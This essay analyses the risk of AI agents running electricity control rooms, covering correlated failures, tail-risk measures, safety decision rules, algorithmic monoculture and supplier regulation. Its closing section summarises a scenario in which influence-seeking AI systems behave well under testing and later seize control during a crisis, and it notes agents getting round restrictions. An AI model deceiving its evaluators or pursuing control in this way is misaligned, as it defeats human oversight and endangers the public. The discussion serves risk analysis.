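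| Design | Loss from one shared failure (customer-hours) | Break-even | Failure-free fleet-years needed as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 20 rooms, 24 hours | 48 million | Once in 750 years | 2,250 |
| 20 rooms, 4 hours | 8 million | Once in 125 years | 375 |
| Improved: 5 rooms, 4 hours | 2 million | Once in 31 years | About 94 |

Even 94 years is too long to wait, but engineers can use tests and simulations to make a more plausible case for a rate below one failure in 31 years than for a rate below one in 750 years.

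The figure for the improved design depends on stopping each fault from spreading. Using four different agents, each in five rooms, would not have the same effect, because failures would be smaller but more frequent, and the expected loss would stay about the same. Staged updates miss some faults, such as a date error that appears everywhere at once. If half of all shared faults still reached all 20 rooms, the average loss would be 5 million customer-hours and break-even would be once in 78 years.

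### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one input of the improved design at a time. If the interval is longer, the agents have to be more reliable.

| Input | Values tried | Break-even: once in |
|---|---|---|
| Current yearly loss, in customer-hours | 147,000 to 38,000 | 17 to 66 years |
| Reduction in separate errors | 90 to 50 percent | 28 to 50 years |
| Time to restore supply | 2 to 24 hours | 16 to 188 years |
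| Rooms affected | 5 to 20 | 31 to 125 years |
| What the agents are compared with | Dispatchers alone, or with a rule-based check | 31 or 83 years |
| Faulty orders that agents miss and dispatchers would catch | 0 to 8 percent | 31 years to never |

Restoring supply faster matters more than modestly improving the agents' accuracy. If the agents cut separate errors by 90 percent instead of 80, break-even moves only from 31 years to 28. Restoring supply in two hours instead of four moves it to 16. So the company would probably gain more from extra drills than from a slightly better model.

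Faulty orders could reverse the result. Dispatchers catch 20 of them each year, and an agent that missed 8 percent of those would lose 64,000 customer-hours a year, the entire saving. The replacement would then be worthwhile only if the agent never caused a fleet-wide failure.

The chance of that failure is the least certain input. Suppose the company's engineers put it between one in 1,000 and one in 20 a year, with one in 100 as their best guess.

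| Yearly chance of a shared failure | Change in expected yearly loss, original design | Change, improved design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −16,000 | −62,000 |
| 1 in 100 | +416,000 | −44,000 |
| 1 in 20 | +2,336,000 | +36,000 |

The company should report this whole range to whoever makes the decision. For the improved design, it could write that the agents would probably save about 44,000 customer-hours a year, but might save 62,000 or lose 36,000, and that they would break even if a shared failure happened once in 31 years. Spanish epidemiologists reported a similar kind of range after the Iberian blackout. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths, with a 95 percent interval from −35 to 330, which includes zero.

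A single score would hide that uncertainty. Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO*, an online self-assessment for grid companies considering AI, gives a risk score from 1 to 45 based on nine categories of consequence. Its questions about manual override, fail-safes and redundancy are useful, but none of them covers the yearly chance that every copy fails. A company using the tool would have to estimate that separately.

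Decision-makers should also know that the next few decades will probably pass without a failure. At an average of one failure every 100 years, the company has a 74 percent chance of having none in 30 years. Even the original design, which would multiply expected loss by about six, would probably look successful for a whole career.

### Harm that grows faster than the outage

The break-even calculation assumes that an hour without power does the same harm in every outage, so a day without power for the whole region counts as 1,200 times as bad as one dispatcher's error. The regional outage may be worse than that, because no neighbouring area can help.

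The evidence on how harm grows with the length of an outage is mixed. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) describes research on "deprivation cost", the idea that a person's suffering rises ever faster the longer they go without something they need. Economic losses don't always follow that pattern. *A Method to estimate the economy-wide consequences* (2025) put the cost to one utility's service area at $1.8 billion for a one-day interruption, $3.7 billion for three days and $15.2 billion for 14 days, so the cost per day fell. *Optimal Distribution System Restoration via Tractable Modeling of Decision-Dependent Interruption Cost* (2024) tested a standard American cost calculator and found that one more hour without power typically costs more after eight hours than after 16.

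Costs may rise faster in very long outages. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, estimated that an outage across the whole of Puerto Rico would have direct costs of $1 billion if it lasted one day, $5 billion for 14 days and $29 billion for 30, so the last 16 days would add $24 billion. The company's 24-hour blackout is too short to show this effect, so the argument that harm grows faster than customer-hours depends mainly on how many people lose power at once. If each customer-hour in a region-wide blackout did twice as much harm as in a local one, break-even for the original design would move from 750 years to 1,500.

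Blackouts can kill people, and official counts can miss some of the deaths. Spain confirmed seven deaths from the 2025 blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated that Spain had 167 more deaths over three days than expected for the time of year (95 percent interval 28 to 300). They found no clear increase in Portugal. They also found none in Spain over the full week, perhaps because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The 2003 blackout in New York, in hot August weather, caused about 90 excess deaths, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*.

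Scaled to a region of two million people, the Spanish estimate would be about seven deaths and the New York figure about 22. These comparisons are crude because the outages differed in length and weather. If deaths were proportional to customer-hours, counting deaths would not change the break-even probability.

The people who gain from the agents may not be those who suffer most when the agents fail. Everyone in the region saves about two minutes a year, and the company may save wages. In Spain, women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of the estimated 167 extra deaths. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that Florida nursing home residents who lost power after Hurricane Irma had roughly 25 percent higher mortality within a week. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6 percent of the city's households include someone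 who uses electric medical equipment, and that neighbourhoods with more such households tend to be poorer. The company should therefore estimate the harm to these groups, and to repair crews, separately.

### Measuring the worst years

Tail measures describe the worst outcomes instead of the average. *Value at risk* is the loss that a company does not exceed in a chosen share of years. *Conditional value at risk* is the average loss in the other years, which are the worst ones. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) describes conditional value at risk as the mean of the large events, and says planners can weigh it against the risk of smaller ones.

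The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. The table uses the original design with a fleet-wide failure once in 750 years, so that expected loss is the same as now. It assumes that separate errors occur at random.

| Customer-hours a year | Dispatchers | Agents, original design |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Value at risk (97.5 percent of years) | 200,000 | 80,000 |
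| Conditional value at risk (worst 2.5 percent) | 236,000 | 2.65 million |

Value at risk makes the agents look much safer because it covers only 39 years in 40, which leaves out a failure that happens once in 750 years. Their value at risk would still be 80,000 if the blackout lasted a month. Conditional value at risk includes the blackout and is 11 times higher for the agents than for the dispatchers.

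Grid planners already use tail measures. ESIG (2024), an association of power system specialists, recommended that planners stop relying on a single criterion and also measure the size of shortages and the risk of extreme ones. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Council sets resource adequacy thresholds for Ninth Power Plan* (2025) gives limits for the US Pacific Northwest. In 39 years out of 40, shortages should last no more than eight hours, reach no more than 1,200 megawatts and total no more than 9,600 megawatt-hours. Such limits suit cold spells and heatwaves, but a company could meet them all and still have a serious risk of fleet-wide failure.

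A different weakness of conditional value at risk is that it can depend mostly on events too large to be in the records. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied outage records from five American utilities. They plotted an exceedance curve, which shows the probability that an event costs more than a given amount. At one utility, the curve implied that a blackout ten times as costly was only about 5.6 times as rare, so each tenfold increase in cost added more to the average loss than the one before. Even assuming that the worst possible case was a month-long total blackout, four of the five utilities would have needed at least 100 times as many recorded events to estimate the mean large loss as reliably as the mean of its logarithm.

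The company has no records of fleet-wide agent failures, so its figure of 2.65 million is only as reliable as the assumed failure rate and loss. It may be more useful to choose a disastrous loss, such as a million customer-hours, and estimate the chance of exceeding it. *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024) uses this approach because it doesn't require an average for the largest events.

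For deaths, safety engineers use an FN-curve, which plots how often an activity is likely to kill *N* or more people against *N*. A similar curve could show how often *N* or more people lose power. With dispatchers in charge, and counting only their switching errors, it would start at two outages a year and end at 20,000 people, the number each outage affects. With the original agents, it would start lower, at 0.4 outages a year, but continue to two million people. The curves cross, so neither option is safer for every size of outage, and the company needs a rule for choosing between them.

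### Four decision rules

The **lowest expected loss** rule favours whichever option does the least harm on average, after adding costs and benefits. American regulators have worked in roughly this way for decades. Federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, according to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The 2023 version of the government's guidance, OMB's *Circular A-4*, told agencies to choose the approach with the greatest net benefits unless a statute required otherwise, and counted fairness and the distribution of effects among the benefits.

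If a shared failure happened once in 100 years, the company would reject the original design and accept the improved one. The improved agents would lose 36,000 customer-hours a year, 16,000 through separate errors and 20,000 through shared failures. Dispatchers with a rule-based check would lose 40,000. Because the difference is small, costs and the risk to crews would probably determine the choice.

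**At least as safe as before.** French railways follow a principle called GAMAB or GAME, which requires a new system's overall risk to be no greater than that of any equivalent existing system (Boucault, *Mixing mainline and urban systems*, 2018). Under *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), guidance from STRMTG, the French regulator of urban and light railways, a project can't offset a weakness in preventing collective accidents, such as derailments, by preventing more accidents to individuals. It can, however, make up for a weak piece of equipment with better equipment elsewhere or with operating rules.

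If a region-wide blackout counts as the grid's version of a collective accident, the original design fails no matter how many separate errors the agents prevent. The improved design also fails unless the company removes as much existing risk of large blackouts as the agents add. It might do this by giving each room an independent copy of the network map, so that an error in one map could no longer mislead all the dispatchers.

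STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) applies the principle to automated road transport, one hazard at a time. A developer who argues by comparison with an existing system must normally choose one that is also automated and has at least two years of service with good results. Two years is long enough to reveal frequent accidents, but two years without a fleet-wide failure is consistent with a yearly chance of one as high as 78 percent. The guide leaves cybersecurity to a separate analysis, so an electricity company that copied the method would have to add an analysis of attacks that reach every control room.

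**As low as reasonably practicable.** Under this British rule, known as ALARP, a company must keep reducing a risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the workplace safety regulator HSE, traces the test to a 1949 court case about a coal mine. A company may therefore have to reduce risk further even after a design passes the break-even point. Suppose the original design lowered expected loss because it caused a fleet-wide failure only once in 1,000 years. Restoring supply in four hours instead of 24 would still save an average of 40,000 customer-hours a year, worth about $9 million to $15 million at the $228 to $370 per customer-hour that Ahmad and Dobson used. If the faster recovery required 80 more dispatchers at $100,000 each a year, the company would have to employ them.

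ALARP also has an upper limit. HSE's 2001 policy document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into broadly acceptable, tolerable and unacceptable. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as unacceptable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, the limit for a blackout that kills 22 people would be once in 2,200 years. The original design could break even on customer-hours and still exceed that limit.

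The average resident's risk of death would still be only about one in nine million a year, assuming one blackout every 100 years that kills 22 of two million people. That is well below the one in a million that HSE regards as very low. HSE developed the 50-death limit for major industrial sites and warns that it may not suit other risks, so it is only a rough guide for a grid. In 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the wider framework's principles.

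The rule also covers risk that moves from one group to another. If a measure adds risk for other people, the company has to subtract that risk from the measure's benefits, according to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*.

Under a **cap on the worst case**, the company rejects any design that could cause more than a fixed amount of harm, however unlikely that harm is. If the cap is 2 million customer-hours from one fault, the company would reject the original design even if it were expected to fail only once in a million years. The improved design passes only if the company can show that no fault could spread beyond five rooms or last more than four hours, and a promise to notice problems during a staged update doesn't show that.

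| Rule | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | Reject | Accept, narrowly |
| GAMAB, with no offsetting of collective risk | Reject | Reject unless another large-blackout risk falls |
| ALARP | Reject | Accept once further measures would cost grossly too much |
| Cap of 2 million customer-hours | Reject | Reject until something other than vigilance enforces the limits |

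The entries assume one shared failure in 100 years. All four rules reject the original design, so the company must change the plan whichever rule is right.

### Average gains against the worst case

The best-known argument for deploying AI because it improves safety on average concerns driverless cars. *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, modelled American road deaths if the cars were allowed onto the roads once they were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver. In the long term, waiting for 75 or 90 percent didn't reduce deaths under any of the conditions they tried, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra called waiting for flawless cars a clear case of "the perfect being the enemy of the good".

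The argument is strong because refusing to deploy can also harm people. A ban on new risks can leave a more dangerous old system in place, and disasters can happen under manual operation too. But the argument's strength depends on how much harm the old system does. Crashes on American roads killed 35,200 people in a single year around the time RAND began this work. In the 20-room example, ten years of delay would add 640,000 lost customer-hours, about a third of the loss from one shared failure in the improved design and little more than 1 percent of the loss from one in the original. The company can reasonably wait for better safeguards, while a road regulator perhaps can't.

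French regulators also reject part of this reasoning. Both STRMTG guides forbid a developer from counting the lives saved when passengers switch from ordinary road vehicles to the new system. The 2022 guide says that counting them would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. RAND's approach saves more lives if passengers do switch, while the French rule prevents a developer from using dangerous roads to justify an unsafe train.

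The case for refusing is strongest when nobody can say how bad the worst outcome would be. Any estimate of average harm then depends on guesses about events that have never happened, and experience can correct those guesses only after a disaster. The people at risk may also have had no say in the decision. HSE takes this view of some hazards. It says that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, and that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". It would also refuse an activity if nobody could be confident that the controls would work in practice. Charles Perrow went further in *Normal Accidents*, arguing that nuclear power should be abandoned.

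But HSE also recognises that rules giving everyone a fixed level of protection can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, at a cost out of proportion to the benefit. The company should apply the same cap to its present arrangements as to new technology, because a whole region can also lose power under human dispatchers, as the Iberian blackout showed.

HSE combines the rules, setting a fixed limit for the gravest risks and comparing costs and benefits below it. That seems right for the 20 rooms. The company could start by installing agents in five rooms that share no login, update channel or network connection with the rest, and keep dispatchers able to restore supply in four hours. The worst fault in the agents could then cut off 500,000 people instead of two million, and the company could measure real takeover times and missed orders before deciding about the other 15 rooms.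 A calculation of averages would show no advantage in starting small, because the saving and the possible loss both fall by three-quarters. Break-even would be once in 125 years, the same as for agents in all 20 rooms with a four-hour recovery.

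## Risks that no single company can see

Starting with five rooms limits the harm the electricity company's agents can do to its own customers, but the calculation leaves out what neighbouring companies have installed.

Suppose ten neighbouring companies each adopt the improved design with the same vendor's agent. Each expects a shared fault to disable five of its rooms for four hours, a loss of 2 million customer-hours. If such a fault occurs once in 50 years, each company expects to lose 24,000 fewer customer-hours a year than with dispatchers. But if the four-hour recovery depends on borrowing crews and power from neighbours, and the fault strikes all ten companies in the same hour, none will have any to lend. If recovery then takes 12 hours, each company loses 6 million customer-hours, and its average annual loss is 56,000 customer-hours higher than with dispatchers.

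A regulator who added up the ten assessments would expect to save 240,000 customer-hours a year, but the true result was a loss of 560,000. The addition is correct, because expected losses add up whether or not the failures are linked, but interactions can change the losses themselves (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*). Each company estimated its loss as if the other nine would still be working. It could hardly have done better alone, because it doesn't know which agents the others use or when they install updates.

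### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

Sharing that information might not be enough. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. It describes firms that know how accurate all their options are, choose sensibly and still end up worse off.

In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

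If two firms use the same hiring algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate fifth, neither firm will hire that person, although an independent evaluator might have noticed the mistake.

The result needs two conditions. For the first, take two independent and equally accurate rankings, and consider only the cases where they disagree about who is best. The candidate at the top of one ranking must still be better, on average, than the candidate in second place. If *π₁* and *π₂* are the values of the first two candidates in one ranking, and *σ₁* is the value of the first candidate in the other:

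E[*π₁* − *π₂* | *π₁* ≠ *σ₁*] > 0

This means the firm hiring second does better with an independent ranking than with a copy of its rival's, if both are equally accurate. The second condition is that this firm gets a better candidate, on average, when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival then more often passes over the best candidate.

Suppose an algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as the human evaluators and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own human evaluator. At some level of accuracy, the firm would do equally well either way. Above that level, the algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it.

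When a firm's rival uses the algorithm, there is a level of accuracy at which the firm does equally well with the algorithm or with its own evaluator. By the second condition, both firms would do better at that level if each used its own evaluator. This is still true if the algorithm is slightly more accurate. If it is much more accurate than people, both firms gain from using it.

The losses in the worked examples are small. With three candidates and one common assumption about errors, the two firms together do about 4 percent worse than they would with human evaluators. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result is 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under other assumptions about errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference or helps.

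In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) study a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice. They show that the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by following their own interests, a result they call "rather reassuring". However, this limit requires each source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly, and it disappears if a source can be arbitrarily bad. A shared defect in an AI agent could violate that condition in the situations that matter most.

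The hiring model applies only loosely to control rooms, because they seldom compete for the same thing. It fits best in an emergency, when ten companies' agents might all choose the same power station as the best source of extra power. The station may be able to supply only one of them, and the other nine will all turn to the same second choice. The model also leaves out simultaneous breakdowns, so any loss from those would add to the loss it describes.

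Companies might be able to avoid copying one another without accepting worse software. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Ten companies could divide such models among themselves, but someone would have to organise this, because a company acting alone has little reason to choose a less popular model.

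### What is known about shared suppliers

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many grid, rail or water companies depend on each AI model. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* reports that the US government doesn't formally recognise the AI sector as critical infrastructure, so the sector lacks the asset mapping and information sharing that come with that status. Pendleton and colleagues describe hundreds of billions of dollars of expected investment going to a handful of AI companies, and they warned in 2024 about a similar concentration among cloud providers. Neither observation shows how much electricity or rail traffic relies on any one of these companies.

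There is better information about finance. In July 2026 the British government designated Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle as critical suppliers to the financial sector (Claims Journal, *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others*, 2026). In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Grid companies can rent computing from the same cloud providers as banks, so one outage could affect payments and control rooms together, a risk that a list of suppliers to finance wouldn't reveal.

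Models from different companies may also fail together because their developers work in similar ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that the models it tested made similar forecasting errors because they had overlapping training data, similar designs, and similar methods of tuning with human feedback. Some of the similarity may instead have arisen because a few of the answers had probably leaked into the training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that whether models agree "too much" depends on what they are compared with. Many models get a hard question wrong simply because it is hard. A regulator could compare the models with human dispatchers by giving both groups the same simulated emergencies and measuring how often members of each group make the same mistake.

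There is even less evidence about deployed agents. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents that share a model or tools may fail together, but say that empirical evidence of this in deployed systems "remains limited". Older research on groups of software agents may not apply to agents based on language models.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes one direct measurement of how often agents err together, from a system of three agents that sorted cases of computer intrusion and hospital readmission. They erred together about 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The agents agreed in 57 percent of the errors, so a supervisor who waited for a disagreement would have missed those errors. But these agents used older kinds of machine learning, and the study didn't test whether sharing a model made the problem worse.

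The lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, because so few AI agents control infrastructure yet. Even if agents at ten companies failed together, each company might record a separate local fault, much as the Polish heat plant mistook a cyberattack for a contractor's error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that detecting and limiting failures that build up across many agents will require measures no single party can carry out.

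### What authorities can require

Most of the rules that apply to infrastructure companies deal with one company or one product at a time. Finance is the main exception.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 for critical infrastructure | One AI system and the companies that make and use it |
| EU law on digital resilience in finance (DORA) | Applied since January 2025 | Each financial firm, and suppliers critical to the sector |
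| British rules on critical third parties | Nine suppliers designated since July 2026 | Suppliers whose failure could disrupt the whole sector |
| US reliability standards for the grid | In force | Mostly one company, with some studies of the whole grid |
| New York's inquiry into AI at utilities | Inventories due in mid-November 2026 | One company at a time, unless the regulator combines the answers |
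| Carnegie's agenda | Proposal, December 2026 | All critical infrastructure |

The AI Act's high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Developers will have to manage risks, test accuracy and robustness, and make human oversight possible. Companies that use the systems will have to assign competent supervisors and monitor the results. An amendment has postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even once they apply, ten companies could all comply while using the same agent and installing its updates on the same night. Reports of serious incidents might reveal this pattern, but only after the incidents had happened.

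In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain why rules of this kind suit AI poorly. Regulators normally assume that a company can foresee and control the risks it creates. But a developer who knows a model's weaknesses doesn't know how customers will use it, and those customers may not know the weaknesses. Some risks appear only when the parts of a system are combined. Reed and his colleagues would keep the company that uses the AI primarily responsible but give suppliers duties in proportion to what they know and control. Microsoft funded the research, although this approach would add to the duties of suppliers like Microsoft.

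Financial supervisors have started to look at the whole chain. DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. Supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on, and in November 2025 they named 19. They can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. In Britain, three regulators have jointly overseen the first four designated suppliers since 13 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). Firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers and for contingency plans (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). Neither regime limits how many firms may depend on one supplier, so regulators can make a shared failure less likely but can't ensure that it stays small.

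In the United States, NERC's standards require companies on the high-voltage grid to manage cyber risks from their suppliers. The strictest rules apply to the control centres that run the most equipment. Ten small centres could therefore face lighter rules than one large one, even if a single login gave access to all ten. NERC also studies the reliability of the whole grid and can send alerts to every company, so it could investigate AI that several companies share.

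State regulators oversee local networks. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI within 60 days and to disclose their AI policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission warned of false outputs, wrong settings, cyberattacks and brittleness. An auditor could look for all of these at a single utility, but if the lists name models and suppliers, the commission could also compare the lists to see which models and suppliers several utilities share. Its definition of AI usefully includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations.

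Pendleton and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, want both governments and companies to apply to AI the practices that have made earlier technologies resilient, before AI is so deeply built into infrastructure that changing course becomes impractical or too expensive. They argue that current investment is large enough to pay for stronger safeguards, but that the opportunity won't last. Their proposal has the right scope, unlike the voluntary guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025, which mainly advises individual companies.

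An electricity regulator could start by copying DORA's registers. For each model, cloud service and update server, it would add up the electricity supply that could be lost if that item failed or sent wrong commands. It would then compare the total with the most the grid can lose at once, which was 3 gigawatts for continental Europe when engineers studied the German solar inverters. Above that limit, the regulator could require companies to install updates on different days, as one company does with its rooms. It could also have all ten companies rehearse losing the same supplier on the same afternoon, which would soon show them that they all rely on the same repair crews.

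Such a register would be valuable to attackers, so the regulator would have to protect it well. Companies may also object that it would reveal commercial secrets. But the regulator could publish how much depends on each supplier in total without naming the companies. That would still let a company tell whether its neighbours were likely to fail with it.

### Could a failure become permanent?

People would eventually restore power after a blackout across ten companies' regions, but some researchers worry about a failure from which society could never recover. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a well-known version of this scenario.

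Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that training could produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Developers keep the systems that perform well, and an influence-seeking system would also perform well, because being useful is a good way to gain responsibility. Tests might not remove such systems, since behaving well in tests would also help them gain influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce them.

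For a long time, these systems would do useful work. Engineers would correct small failures, perhaps so successfully that no medium-sized failure would reveal the danger. Meanwhile, society would come to depend on AI so heavily that "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". Christiano expects the breakdown to begin during a war, natural disaster or cyberattack. A few systems would fail in unfamiliar conditions, making conditions stranger for the rest, and frightened people would make mistakes too. The influence-seeking systems would then stop cooperating because they would have more to gain from controlling what was left. People could not rebuild as they do after an ordinary disaster, because these systems would be too capable to remove.

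Early replies to Christiano mostly argued that the danger was broader than he described. One commenter thought that no single story could cover most of the risk, and worried that a vivid one would make readers forget the others. Another thought his wording hid the possibility that AI systems would take control by military force. Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. There is also little evidence that current agents seek influence for its own sake, which is crucial to his scenario. Agents that get round restrictions mostly do so to finish a task someone gave them.

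Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to test such scenarios. They separate common-mode failure (also called common-cause failure) from cascades, and note that simultaneous failures alone aren't enough to show a cascade. The two need different remedies. If one update stops the agents at ten companies, staggering updates would help. If the resulting blackout cuts off phone service for repair crews, the phone network needs bigger batteries.

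For the harm to be permanent, one of three things would have to happen: everyone dies, civilisation loses the ability to recover, or people lose all realistic means of regaining influence over the future. Anyone who predicts such an outcome has to explain how a fault spreads, why people can't stop it, and why they can't recover later. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the next, and a failure to recover within a fixed period wouldn't prove that recovery was impossible.

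The danger is still worth taking seriously. As Pendleton and colleagues point out, AI needs electricity, water and communications, and the companies that supply them increasingly need AI. A grid might therefore depend on AI agents in a data centre that can't run for long without power from that grid. Automation could also remove the people who know how to restart the grid. A country might reach this point gradually, without any one company making an unreasonable decision, because years without a failure would seem to justify each step.

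However, the largest failures so far have been temporary. Spain and Portugal had power again within a day of the Iberian blackout, and Amazon's engineers restored most of its cloud services in less than a day. Countries use different equipment and have different institutions, so some could probably help others. AI still controls very little infrastructure, and governments have time to keep manual controls and trained staff. A scenario that requires many separate things to go wrong is also less likely than any one of them.

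That last argument can mislead, though. If six steps each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, all six would happen only once in a million cases. But a shortage of skilled staff would make it harder both to stop a failure and to recover from it, so those steps aren't independent. Multiplying their chances would make the outcome look too unlikely, as it did for the 20 agents.

The case for planning against a national or international outage that lasts for weeks is much stronger than the case for expecting permanent collapse. Such an outage could kill many people without meeting any of the three conditions. A shared fault and a shortage of people who can work without the software would be enough to cause it, even if no AI sought influence. Governments can check for that shortage now by testing whether crews could restart part of the grid with every AI system switched off, and can repeat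 the test as automation spreads. If each restart took longer than the last, the country would be moving towards the point that Christiano describes, whatever the AI systems' goals were.
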